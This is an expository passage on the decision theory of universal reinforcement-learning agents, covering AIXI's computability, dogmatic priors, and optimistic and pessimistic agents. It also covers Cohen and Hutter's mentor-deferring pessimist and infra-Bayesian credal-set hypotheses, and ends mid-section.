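Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) that an optimal policy exists for discounted rewards. They also allow discount factors with an infinite sum, as long as the expected reward still to come tends to zero. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument for continuous utilities. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a utility function that is 1 if the agent ever takes action 1 and 0 otherwise is discontinuous at any history where the agent never takes action 1, but taking action 1 immediately is optimal.

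### When waiting is always better

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a discontinuous utility with no optimal policy. At each step, the agent chooses action 0 or action 1. It receives a single payment when it first chooses 1, and the payment at step t is 1 − 1/t, without discounting. The payment is therefore 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting another step always raises the payment, but an agent that waits forever receives 0.

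The supremum is 1, and no policy reaches it. Randomised policies don't reach it either, because an average of utilities below 1 is also below 1. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent always chooses 0. That history has utility 0, but histories that agree with it for longer and longer have utilities that approach 1.

Mennen had used the same payments to show how an agent can fail if at each step it takes the action whose possible payments have the highest supremum. Choosing 1 at step t gives 1 − 1/t, while waiting keeps the supremum at 1, so the agent waits forever and receives nothing. Mennen suggests that the agent instead choose, at the start, a policy within some small ε of the supremum and follow it from then on. With ε = 0.01, it could plan to choose 1 at step 101 and receive about 0.9901.

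Discounting also solves the problem in this example. With discount factors 2^(−t), the payment is worth 0 at step 1, 1/8 at step 2, 1/12 at step 3, and less at each later step, so the best policy is to choose 1 at step 2.

### Approximating the Choquet value from below

An optimal policy may exist even though no program can compute its value. Wyeth and Hutter's main computability theorem concerns a utility function on infinite histories that is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. It has two parts:

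- If the probabilities that a policy and an environment give to finite histories are lower semicomputable, so is the policy's Choquet value.
- If the environment is lower semicomputable, so is the highest Choquet value that any policy achieves in it.

To see why, write x⁻ for the history x without its last step and ν^π(x) for the probability that the interaction begins with x. The Choquet value is then

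u_min(empty history) + Σ ν^π(x) · (u_min(x) − u_min(x⁻)),

where the sum runs over all non-empty finite histories. At the start, we credit the agent with the lowest possible utility. Each new step rules out some continuations, so the worst remaining one can only get better, and we credit the agent with the improvement. If the history stops at x, the credits add up to u_min(x). If it never stops, continuity ensures that they add up to the utility of the whole history.

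No term after the first is negative, so replacing each ν^π(x) with a lower estimate gives a lower bound on the value. The bounds rise to the value itself as we improve the estimates and include longer histories.

In the earlier example, where the utility of a sequence is the number it represents in binary, a 1 in position k adds 2^(−k) to u_min, and a 0 adds nothing. Under the half-lost semimeasure, the probability of a 1 in any position is 1/4, so the lower bounds after one, two and three symbols are 1/8, 3/16 and 7/32, and they approach the Choquet value of 1/4.

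If the utilities themselves are only lower semicomputable, a program must also approximate u_min from below. To confirm that u_min(x) exceeds a number q, it must check infinitely many continuations of x, but it can confirm each one after reading a finite part, which also confirms every other continuation that begins the same way. Suppose all the continuations have utilities above q and the program never finishes. Then there are arbitrarily long beginnings that it hasn't confirmed. By Kőnig's lemma, an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each node contains an infinite path, so the program would never confirm some infinite continuation. This is impossible because that continuation's utility is above q, so the program finishes after finitely many checks.

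There are only finitely many deterministic ways to choose actions during the first n steps, so a program can compute lower bounds on the values of all of them and keep the highest bound found so far. As n grows, this bound rises to the optimal value.

### Why the theorem fails for other utilities of finite histories

On the death reading, the value depends on the probability of stopping at each history x. This probability is the semimeasure loss, the difference between the probability of x and the total probability of its one-step extensions. A program can approximate both of these probabilities from below, but their difference may rise and fall as the estimates improve. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth gives this as the reason the value may not be lower semicomputable even if the utilities of finite histories are computable.

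For example, suppose an agent gives utility 1 to a history that stops before the first percept and 0 to every other history. Its only hypothesis is a program that searches for a counterexample to some mathematical conjecture and prints 0s forever if it finds one. Until the search succeeds, the estimated probability of a first percept is 0, so the estimated value is 1. If the program finds a counterexample, the estimate falls to 0. A program that could approximate such values from below for every search could recognise all the searches that never succeed, which no program can do.

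Negative rewards cause the same problem for the recursive value. If every reward is −1, the recursive value is −Σ γ_t · (the probability of reaching the t-th reward). A program can approximate these probabilities from below, so it can approximate the value from above but in general not from below. If some rewards are positive and others negative, the value is the difference between two sums that a program can approximate from below, so it is still limit-computable.

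The Choquet value avoids this. If the possible rewards are −1 and 0 and the discount factors sum to 1, it equals

−1 + Σ_t Σ_{h of length t} ν^π(h) · γ_t · (r_t + 1).

No term after the −1 is negative. A history is valued as if it received the worst reward at every step after it stops, so finding out that it continues further cannot lower its value.

The death reading allows values that are not Choquet integrals, because the designer may make stopping better than the worst continuation, as negative rewards do, or worse than every continuation. Some of these values are still lower semicomputable. For example, stopping at x could be worth u_min(x) − 2^(−length(x)), slightly less than any continuation. Like u_min(x), this number never falls as the history grows, so the formula with credits still works if u_min is computable.

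### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter use halting oracles to measure how uncomputable AIXI is. A first-level halting oracle decides whether any ordinary program halts. A second-level oracle does the same for programs that can consult a first-level oracle, and so on. A function is limit-computable exactly when a program with a first-level oracle can compute it. The table shows the oracle level that suffices for each agent when rewards are between 0 and 1. Level 0 means an ordinary program suffices.

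| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within a fixed ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never loses probability | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI, recursive value | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, iterative value | 3 | 2 |

Exactly optimal policies are harder to compute because actions can tie. Sufficiently precise estimates show which of two actions is better if their values differ, but no finite precision can confirm that the values are equal. An agent that accepts an error of ε can stop once its estimates are precise enough.

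The iterative value is harder to compute than the recursive value because it counts only histories that never stop. As the horizon grows, the iterative total may rise because new rewards arrive or fall because a history has ended, whereas the recursive total never falls if rewards are non-negative. Leike and Hutter also construct a universal mixture for which no limit-computable policy stays within a certain ε of the optimal iterative value.

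AIXI itself is provably uncomputable, whichever universal computer defines its mixture. Suppose its policy were computable. An environment could then simulate the policy, giving reward 0 while the agent follows it and reward 1 at every step after the agent deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. While AIXI follows its policy, it learns to predict rewards of 0, and its estimate of its own value eventually falls below w. But deviating is worth at least w, because the environment assigns probability 1 to everything AIXI has seen, which keeps its weight at or above w, and it gives reward 1 forever after a deviation. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

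Wyeth and Hutter's theorem does not improve the result that some policy within ε of recursive AIXI is limit-computable, since that result needs only a limit-computable value. Rising lower bounds on each action's value do not show which action is better, because the smaller bound may still overtake the larger. The theorem also does not cover the Shannon knowledge-seeking agent, because −log ξ falls as the estimate of ξ rises. Leike and Hutter show that the values of knowledge-seeking agents are limit-computable for a fixed finite horizon, but their proof does not work for an infinite discounted horizon.

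Lower semicomputability may be more useful for AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. Before every action, AIXItl runs each program of length at most l for at most t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of that action's value. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program's estimates are never too high, and it follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. If a value can be approximated from below, a program's estimates can become increasingly accurate without ever being too high. Wyeth and Hutter note that lower semicomputability can help to show that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of the proof system, and that the same applies to Choquet values.

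### Why the best plan stays best

An agent that reconsiders its plan at each step can do badly even if an optimal policy exists. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can move right or up, where moving up at step k pays k/(k + 1). The agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At step 1, it prefers 2/3 at step 2 to 1/2 now, so it moves right, planning to move up next. At step 2, it prefers 3/4 at step 3 to 2/3 now, so it moves right again. The same happens at every later step, so it never receives anything. They call a way of discounting time-consistent if the agent never changes its plans in this way.

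Utility-based AIXI evaluates whole histories with one fixed function, so its preferences do not shift like this. Missing probability does not make it abandon its plan either, even if it assumes the worst. To see why, suppose the agent has reached a history h. Its value at the start consists of three parts:

1. For each history before h at which the interaction might have stopped, the probability of stopping there times u_min.
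2. The expected utility from histories that branched off before h.
3. The expected utility from histories that begin with h, including those that stop later.

The agent's choices after h affect only the third part. They cannot change the worst continuation of a history that stopped earlier. If another plan from h onwards increased the third part, it would also increase the value at the start, so the original policy would not have been optimal. A policy that maximises the Choquet value at the start therefore remains optimal after every history it reaches with positive probability.

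Suppose the first symbol was 1 in the earlier choice between a payment of 0.4 and a bet on the second symbol of the half-lost semimeasure. The third part is then 1/4 · 1/2 = 0.125 if the agent bets and 1/4 · 0.4 = 0.1 if it takes the payment. Bayes' rule would divide both numbers by the probability of the first symbol, 1/4, without changing which is larger. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent can skip this division, and that dividing often makes a lower semicomputable belief only limit-computable.

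The choice also stays the same if the agent updates every distribution in the core by Bayes' rule and then uses the worst one. The worst distribution assigns the half of the probability lost at the start to histories in which the first symbol is 1 and the agent bets and loses. The first symbol is then 1 with probability 3/4, so betting is worth 0.125 / 0.75 ≈ 0.17 and taking the payment is worth 0.1 / 0.75 ≈ 0.13. With more general credal sets, the worst case after h may depend on the agent's plan, and an agent that updates this way may then abandon the plan it made at the start.

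## Several priors or several environments: optimistic and pessimistic universal agents

The core represents uncertainty about where to assign the probability that a single universal mixture loses. A designer may also doubt the mixture itself, because its weights depend on an arbitrary choice of computer. The agent can then hold several priors, or consider several environments separately instead of averaging over them. Either way, it needs a rule for combining the resulting values, and researchers have studied both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic rules.

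### How much the choice of computer matters

The choice of universal computer used to define the complexity K(ν) matters little for prediction. Switching to another changes every complexity by at most a constant, so it changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no such guarantee can hold for AIXI.

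If ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is any environment in AIXI's class, then 0.999ρ + 0.001ξ is also a universal mixture, because it still gives every environment in the class some weight. A universal prior can therefore put almost all its weight on any single environment in the class.

The dogmatic prior mentioned earlier uses this freedom. Its favoured environment ν behaves exactly like ξ until the agent deviates from a chosen computable policy π, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The prior mixes ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the discount factors are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1.

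1. The prior gives ν a weight of 10/11 and ξ a weight of 1/11.
2. While the agent follows π, both give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes these weights.
3. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09.
4. Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for it. As long as that is above 0.1, AIXI follows π.

For example, π could be a policy that correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence, earning an average reward of 1/3. AIXI would keep following π, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

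Another prior makes AIXI indifferent between all policies if it maximizes reward over only the first m steps. Suppose there are two actions. The computer that defines this prior reads m random bits and uses them to decide which of the agent's first m actions to swap for the other one. Each action is as likely to be swapped as not, so the two actions have the same consequences under the mixture.

Requiring that such computers and some standard computer can simulate each other with short programs would still allow some dogmatic computers. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic computer needs only 4 extra bits to simulate the standard one. The length of the program for the reverse simulation depends on the complexity of π, which is low for a policy such as always doing nothing. Leike and Hutter add that this requirement only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard computer. In *AIXI can be arbitrarily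 bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that no single prior is correct and proposes a learning phase in which an operator forces the agent to try various actions. This would refute a false threat of zero reward, but if the threat were true, the operator would bring about the zero reward.

### Keeping every universal prior

Another response is to keep all universal priors and apply a decision rule for sets of beliefs. Leike and Hutter do not consider this, but their constructions imply that the usual rules would then exclude almost nothing.

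For any computable policy π and any number of steps n, some dogmatic prior makes π's actions the only optimal ones for the first n steps. E-admissibility requires a policy to be optimal under only one belief, so it cannot exclude π because of anything it does in those steps, even if it does nothing at all. (The argument may fail for an infinite history along which π's expected value falls towards zero, because no single threshold ε then works at every step.)

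Maximin would not help either, because it ranks all policies equally. Universal priors can give a weight arbitrarily close to 1 to an environment where every reward is 0, so every policy's worst-case value over all universal priors is 0. Maximax also ranks all policies equally, because universal priors can give the same weight to an environment where every reward is 1.

Pareto optimality is a weaker test that does not require a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments. If a rival policy differs from a policy π at some history, the class contains an environment that leads to this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. So the agent has to work with fewer priors or fewer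 environments.

### Accepting both sides of a bet

*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) derives an optimistic rule by weakening the axioms that require a single probability. The strict axioms, like de Finetti's argument, treat the two sides of a bet symmetrically, so an agent accepts a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the opposite bet.

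Under the weaker axioms, an agent must accept the opposite of any bet it rejects, but it may accept both a bet and its opposite. It must also reject sums and positive multiples of the bets it rejects, and any bet that is certain to lose. Such an agent behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and accepted a bet when the expected payoff is positive under at least one of them. Reversing the roles of acceptance and rejection gives a pessimist, which accepts a bet only if it is favorable under every probability in the set.

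Suppose the probability that the next symbol is 1 lies between 1/4 and 3/4. One bet wins 1 if the symbol is 1 and loses 2 if it is 0. Another wins 1 if the symbol is 0 and loses 2 if it is 1. Each has an expected payoff of 1/4 under the most favourable probability, so the optimist accepts each when offered alone. Together the bets lose 1 whichever symbol comes next, so the optimist can accept a sure loss. This differs from Elga's example, in which permissive agents can miss a sure gain.

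Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent makes one choice at a time, so it never faces both bets together. They add that an agent may have to accept a bet to learn its outcome, and that what it learns early can bring higher rewards later. They intend the weaker axioms for agents that cannot plan their whole future.

An optimistic agent with several priors values each policy under the prior most favorable to it, then chooses the policy with the highest value. The designer could take a few computers that seem natural, such as one based on the programming language C and one based on Haskell, and use the universal mixture for each as a prior. Sunehag and Hutter say in *Optimistic AIXI* that using several priors makes the choice of computer less arbitrary.

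An optimist and a maximin agent act differently if the set contains ξ and the dogmatic prior built from it. The dogmatic prior never gives a policy a higher value than ξ does, because it mixes ξ with an environment that is either the same or worse. The optimist therefore follows a policy that is optimal under ξ, while the maximin agent follows one that is optimal under the dogmatic prior. A prior that overestimates reward would mislead the optimist, but the optimist can discover the error by acting on the estimate. An agent that avoids an action because its prior predicts low reward never tests that prediction.

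### Optimism until refuted

The agent can also apply the rule directly to environments. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, begin with a finite class of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Among the environments that agree with the history so far, find the one in which some policy achieves the highest value.
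2. Follow that policy until a percept contradicts the environment.
3. Remove every environment that the history contradicts, and start again.

Since the class is finite, the contradictions eventually stop. The agent may still be following a false hypothesis, but it then receives exactly the rewards that hypothesis predicts. Those rewards are at least as good as the best available in the true environment, since the true environment was also a candidate. The agent therefore acts optimally from then on.

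The number of errors before that has a limit. Let N be the number of environments and γ^k the weight of a reward k steps ahead. The agent's policy falls more than ε short of the optimum in at most

(N − 1) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. With 11 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 460 steps. (Values are not rescaled here, so the highest possible value is 10.) An error of this size can only occur shortly before a contradiction. If the hypothesis predicts the next 46 or so steps correctly, the agent receives the promised rewards in those steps, and all later rewards together are worth less than 0.1.

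A bound that grows with the number of environments is of little use for large classes, so Sunehag and Hutter later built environments out of "laws". A law predicts only some features of the next percept. If a percept consists of 20 constant binary features, there are 2^20 (about a million) possible environments but only 40 laws, one for each value of each feature. An observation that contradicts a law rules out every environment that uses it. The true environment's 20 laws are never contradicted, so at most the other 20 can be. This lowers the bound on the number of steps with errors from about 48 million to about 920.

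A random environment may never contradict the history outright, so the agent removes an environment once the probability it gives to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability that any environment in the class gives to it. Suppose a reward arrives with probability 0.5 at each step, but one environment in the class puts the probability at 0.9. The ratio of the probability this environment gives to the history to the true probability is typically multiplied by 0.6 at each step, so with z = 0.001 the agent removes the environment after about 14 steps.

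The agent could remove the true environment by bad luck. With N environments, it still comes within any ε of optimal, and stays there, with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1). For 11 environments and z = 0.001, this is 99%. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

Neither theorem covers all computable environments, of which there are infinitely many. For infinite classes, Sunehag and Hutter's agent adds environments gradually. If the environments are deterministic and the agent maximizes only the next reward, it can add them slowly enough that the proportion of steps with errors tends to zero.

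An optimistic agent can leave some options unexplored. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the agent never tries the first. Some agents with separate exploration phases would try it, because they choose the most uncertain option. The optimistic agent would choose an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85 over either of these.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case instead of the best. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its weights on a countable class of environments. At each step, it ranks the environments by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a chosen share β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over these environments.

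Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. With β = 0.8, the agent considers the first two environments, and with β = 0.9 it considers the first three. A higher β makes it more pessimistic.

Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can let a mentor choose an action. The mentor might be a person or a policy that is known to be safe. The agent learns how the mentor behaves from the mentor's observed actions. To decide when to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current weights, and calculates the value of the modeled mentor's policy in that environment. If this exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the agent defers. It also defers whenever its own pessimistic value is 0.

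Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, up to an error that tends to zero, and that the probability of asking also tends to zero. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent's class contains the true environment (realizability).
- The agent's models of the mentor include the mentor's actual policy.
- Every reward the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive number, although the agent considers a reward of 0 possible.

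### Avoiding what has never happened

The second guarantee concerns safety. Let E be an event that has not happened yet, such as a particular kind of accident. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has caused it first. The designer does not have to describe E to the agent or even know what it is.

The proof uses an environment μ_E that behaves like the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior uses the same device, with a deviation from π in place of the event E. Observations made before E cannot distinguish μ_E from the true environment. If μ_E is among the environments the agent considers, causing E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or, if every option has a pessimistic value of 0, asks the mentor.

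For this to work, the class must contain μ_E as well as the true environment. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory, and by requiring that a program can also detect E within related limits. If w is the initial weight of μ_E, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

This can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor choose every action for a long initial period would increase the weight of the true environment, and with it the weight of μ_E.

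The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it also discourages harmless or useful novelties. But the agent does not merely copy its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

### A safe action and an untried one

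Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.4. The agent has never tried the other action, which always gives 1 in a good environment and 0 in a bad one. The agent assigns each environment a weight of 1/2 and can switch between the actions at any time. Let γ be 0.9, and again scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1.

The optimist evaluates the untried action in the good environment, where it is worth 1, and so tries it. The first reward shows which environment is real. In the good environment, the agent continues to receive 1. In the bad one, it returns to the safe action after a single step without reward, so its policy is worth 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36 instead of 0.4.

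The pessimist considers both environments if β is at least 1/2. Trying the action once and then keeping the better action is worth 0.36 in the worst case, while always playing safe is worth 0.4. The pessimist therefore plays safe to avoid a possible loss of 0.04, even though it might gain 0.6. The safe action gives the same rewards in both environments, so without the mentor the pessimist never learns which one it is in.

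A Bayesian agent with a single prior would try the action once if it gave the good environment a weight above 1/16. Its choice depends on the prior, and this weight can be arbitrarily small under a universal prior.

The mentor can change the outcome for the pessimist. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor always takes the untried action, and the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2. With probability 1/2, the agent draws the good environment, where the mentor's policy is worth 1, which is 0.6 more than the pessimistic value. The margin is below 0.6 with probability 0.3, so the agent asks the mentor with probability 0.15 at each step. It learns which environment it is in as soon as the mentor acts. (The assumption of positive rewards would require the bad environment to pay a small amount, such as 0.01.) If the agent instead knows that the mentor always plays safe, it never asks and receives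 0.4 forever. This satisfies the guarantee because the mentor would do no better.

### When the bad environment is a trap

Now suppose that in the bad environment, trying the action once reduces every later reward to 0, whatever the agent does. The values of the two policies in each case are:

| Agent | Good environment | Bad environment, agent can switch back | Bad environment, trap |
|---|---|---|---|
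| Optimist | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Pessimist without the mentor's help | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best policy if the environment is known | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The optimist still tries the action, and in the bad environment it loses everything. This does not contradict the theorems about optimism, which compare the agent only with the best policy from its current history onwards. Entering the trap counts as a single error. After that, every policy is worth 0, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge this problem and point out that an agent could satisfy such a guarantee by destroying itself.

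The pessimist avoids the trap when it chooses its own actions. But the calculation for asking the mentor stays the same, so the agent would still enter the trap if the mentor took the untried action. The safety guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes, so the designer has to trust the mentor to avoid them.

Other ways of exploring, such as Thompson sampling, also have trouble with traps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that Thompson sampling's average regret tends to zero, but the proof assumes recoverability, which means roughly that early mistakes do not permanently ruin the agent's prospects.

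Sunehag and Hutter suggest combining the two attitudes. The agent first rules out any action that would lead to disaster in some environment it considers possible, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In the example, it would try the action if it could switch back. If the bad environment might be a trap, it would refuse and so never discover the good environment. If one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which, the first step rules out both. The agent then has to reconsider both, and no agent can guarantee a good result.

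These results also depend on realizability. If the untried action's true reward is 0.7, trying it once rules out both environments. The optimist then has no hypothesis left to follow, and the pessimist cannot apply Bayes' rule, because each of its environments assigned the observed reward probability 0.

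## Hypotheses that leave part of the world open: infra-Bayesian agents

If an agent considers only rewards of 0 and 1 possible, observing a reward of 0.7 rules out all its hypotheses. The hypothesis that an action's reward is above 0.5 is consistent with that observation, and it still implies that the action is better than a guaranteed reward of 0.4. Such a hypothesis is incomplete because it specifies one feature of the world and leaves the rest open. It corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that have that feature.

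Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, developed a theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses. She began with prediction and then, with Alex Appel, extended the theory to agents that act. Their agent has a prior over credal sets. To value a policy, it finds the worst case within each set and averages these worst cases using the prior weights.

### What a forecaster can learn from incomplete models

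In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) considers a forecaster that gives probabilities for the entire future after each observation in a sequence. Each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences. Her main example is the pattern Lattimore and colleagues had studied, in which every second bit copies the bit before it and the other bits may be anything.

She proves that, for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster that converges to every model in the collection that contains the true distribution. For each such model M, the distance between the forecast and M, conditioned on the observations so far, tends to zero with probability one. An adversary may choose the true distribution from M, and may even choose each observation in response to the forecasts.

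The distance is a version of the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into another. Kosoy rescales it at each step so that the next few observations always matter. Without rescaling, two sequences normally count as close if they first differ far in the future, so all sequences that agree with a long history are close. Every forecast would then soon be close to M, and the theorem would be trivial. In the example, the forecaster's probability that two paired bits will match tends to 1, both for the next pair and for the pair any fixed number of steps ahead. Ordinary Bayesian convergence would also give a high probability that all future pairs will match, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

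The proof uses betting. If the forecaster kept giving a match a probability of only 0.7, a gambler could pay 0.7 for a bet that pays 1 on a match, and would gain 0.3 on every pair. Kosoy associates each model with gamblers who make such bets whenever the forecast lies outside the model. She uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some forecast leaves the gamblers as a group without a net profit, whatever happens, so each gambler's total profit has a limit. If the limit for the first gambler were 30, the forecast could be off by 0.3 on at most 100 pairs. The method adapts logical induction, an earlier technique for assigning mathematical statements probabilities that no efficient gambler can exploit.

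Incomplete models are more flexible than sleeping experts, which predict everything at some times and nothing at others. An incomplete model can require the next observation to be an odd number without favouring any particular one. It can also describe a noisy sensor that outputs one of its three possible readings uniformly at random with probability 0.3 and otherwise reports the real state. Such a model requires only that each reading has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step.

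The theorem covers random patterns as well as deterministic ones. Lattimore and colleagues had left the random case open for the universal mixture. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not analyse how much computation the forecaster would need.

### From forecasts to actions

In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. In the founding text, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Kosoy argue that a real agent is always in this position, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents more complex than it.

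Suppose hypothesis i is a set of environments M_i with prior weight w_i. The value of a policy π with utility u is then

V(π) = Σ_i w_i · min_{μ ∈ M_i} E_μ^π[u],

where E_μ^π is the expectation when π acts in μ. Appel and Kosoy call the imagined adversary who picks the worst environment Murphy.

Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.7 to the hypothesis that every even bit is 0 and the odd bits are open, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that anything can happen. A bet that pays 1 if the next even bit is 0 is worth 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7, so the agent prefers it to a sure 0.4. If the agent merged the two hypotheses into one credal set, the bet would be worth 0. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the weighted combination a classical mixture and the merged one a Knightian mixture. An agent may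 use both at different levels of the same belief.

### The exact difference from AIXI

AIXI with the Choquet value already has this form. The Choquet value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values under its components, so the agent takes the worst case over the core of each semimeasure and averages the results with weights 2^(−K(ν)). The two theories differ in which credal sets they allow as hypotheses.

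A semimeasure can express the hypothesis that the first ten bits are 0 and that anything may follow. It gives probability 1 to each string of up to ten 0s and probability 0 to every longer string. But the probability lost after the tenth bit may go to any continuation, so a semimeasure cannot leave the eleventh bit open and then predict the twelfth.

One example is the hypothesis that every even bit is 0 and the odd bits are unspecified. It corresponds to the credal set E of all distributions under which bits 2, 4, 6 and so on are 0 with probability 1.

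E contains a distribution that always produces 0000… and another that always produces 1000…, so the lowest probability of every non-empty string is 0, as it was for the hypothesis that the second bit copies the first. A semimeasure with E as its core would therefore have to assign 0 to every non-empty string. But the core of that semimeasure contains every distribution, including the one that always produces 1111…, which is not in E, so no semimeasure has E as its core.

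So no semimeasure has E as its core. A bet that pays 1 if the second bit is 0 is worth 1 under E but 0 under the semimeasure that gives each string its lowest probability under E.

The noisy sensor is a less extreme case. Its lowest probability for a string of n readings is 0.1^n, and the semimeasure with these values loses 70% of the remaining probability at each step. An adversary could assign the lost probability to the sequence in which the first reading repeats forever. The first reading then has probability 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, while that reading followed by a specific different reading has probability 0.01. The conditional probability of the different reading is 0.01/0.8, or about 0.013, although the sensor guarantees at least 0.1.

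A second difference is that in Wyeth and Hutter's definition, the worst continuation of a stopped history may change the agent's own later actions. Murphy can choose only the environment, so the agent's policy still determines its actions. In the earlier example with the half-lost semimeasure, this made a plan to take the sure payment attractive at the start and unattractive after the first symbol. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore needs its own way to keep to a plan.

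AIXI can still learn the even bits. Its mixture contains many complete hypotheses that combine zeros on the even bits with some guess about the odd ones, and the normalised mixture learns any computable pattern of this kind. Matolcsi (2023) reports this result in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, though he thinks learning such a simple rule should not require a hard theorem. Incomplete hypotheses must therefore have their advantage in other cases, such as random patterns or decisions that also depend on the odd bits. If none of AIXI's hypotheses describes the odd bits, it may assign them confident but wrong probabilities. Under E alone, a bet on an odd bit has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1.

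### A prior over incomplete hypotheses

AIXI gets its hypotheses from a list of programs. An infra-Bayesian AIXI would need a similar list of credal sets, with more weight on the simpler ones.

One proposal uses oracle machines, where the oracle is an outside source of bits. Its answers are unrestricted, unlike those of the halting and reflective oracles described earlier. A program may flip coins, request bits from the oracle, and print symbols. Each way of answering the requests produces a distribution over outputs, and the program's credal set is the smallest closed convex set containing all these distributions. A short program that alternately prints a requested bit and a 0 expresses the even-bits hypothesis. A program that never requests a bit expresses an ordinary semimeasure. If such a program stops printing and the oracle supplies everything that follows, its credal set is the core.

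Another proposal is to describe hypotheses by sentences in a logic. Joining two sentences with "and" takes the intersection of their credal sets, and joining them with "or" takes the smallest closed convex set that contains both. For example, "the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are independent fair coin flips" picks out a single distribution, while either half alone leaves the other bits unspecified. A prior can give shorter sentences more weight. The LessWrong index *Infra-Bayesianism* lists a July 2023 post on infra-Bayesian logic.

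Neither proposal guarantees that an agent can learn every hypothesis on its list. Matolcsi points out that every environment is also an incomplete hypothesis whose credal set has one member, so traps are as much of a problem for these agents as for others.

### How news can reverse a choice

An agent that learns must update its credal sets. The obvious method is to update every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule, but this can make a maximin agent abandon its own plan.

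In Ellsberg's urn, the unknown probability q of blue lies between 0 and 2/3. A maximin agent prefers a bet that pays 1 on "blue or yellow" to one that pays 1 on "red or yellow", because the lower expectation is 2/3 for the first bet and 1/3 for the second.

Now the agent learns that the marble is not yellow. The first bet then wins only on blue, and the second only on red. Bayes' rule gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which ranges from 1 at q = 0 to 1/3 at q = 2/3. The probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation is now 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent prefers to switch to the bet on red.

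The reversal can cost the agent money. Suppose it starts with the bet on "red or yellow" and pays 0.2 to exchange it for "blue or yellow". If the marble is yellow, both bets win, so the exchange gained the agent nothing. If the marble is not yellow, the agent pays another 0.2 to switch back. Whatever the colour, it ends up worse off than if it had kept its first bet. An agent that foresaw the switch could avoid this loss, but it still could not carry out its preferred plan.

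The preference reverses even though the news rules out only yellow, on which both bets pay the same. It reverses because the worst value of q changes. Before the news, a high q is bad for "red or yellow", and q does not matter for "blue or yellow". After the news, a low q is bad for blue. At q = 0, however, yellow had a probability of 2/3 before the news, and both bets would have won on it. Updating by Bayes' rule leaves out these wins, which had made up for the low probability of blue.

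### Affine measures

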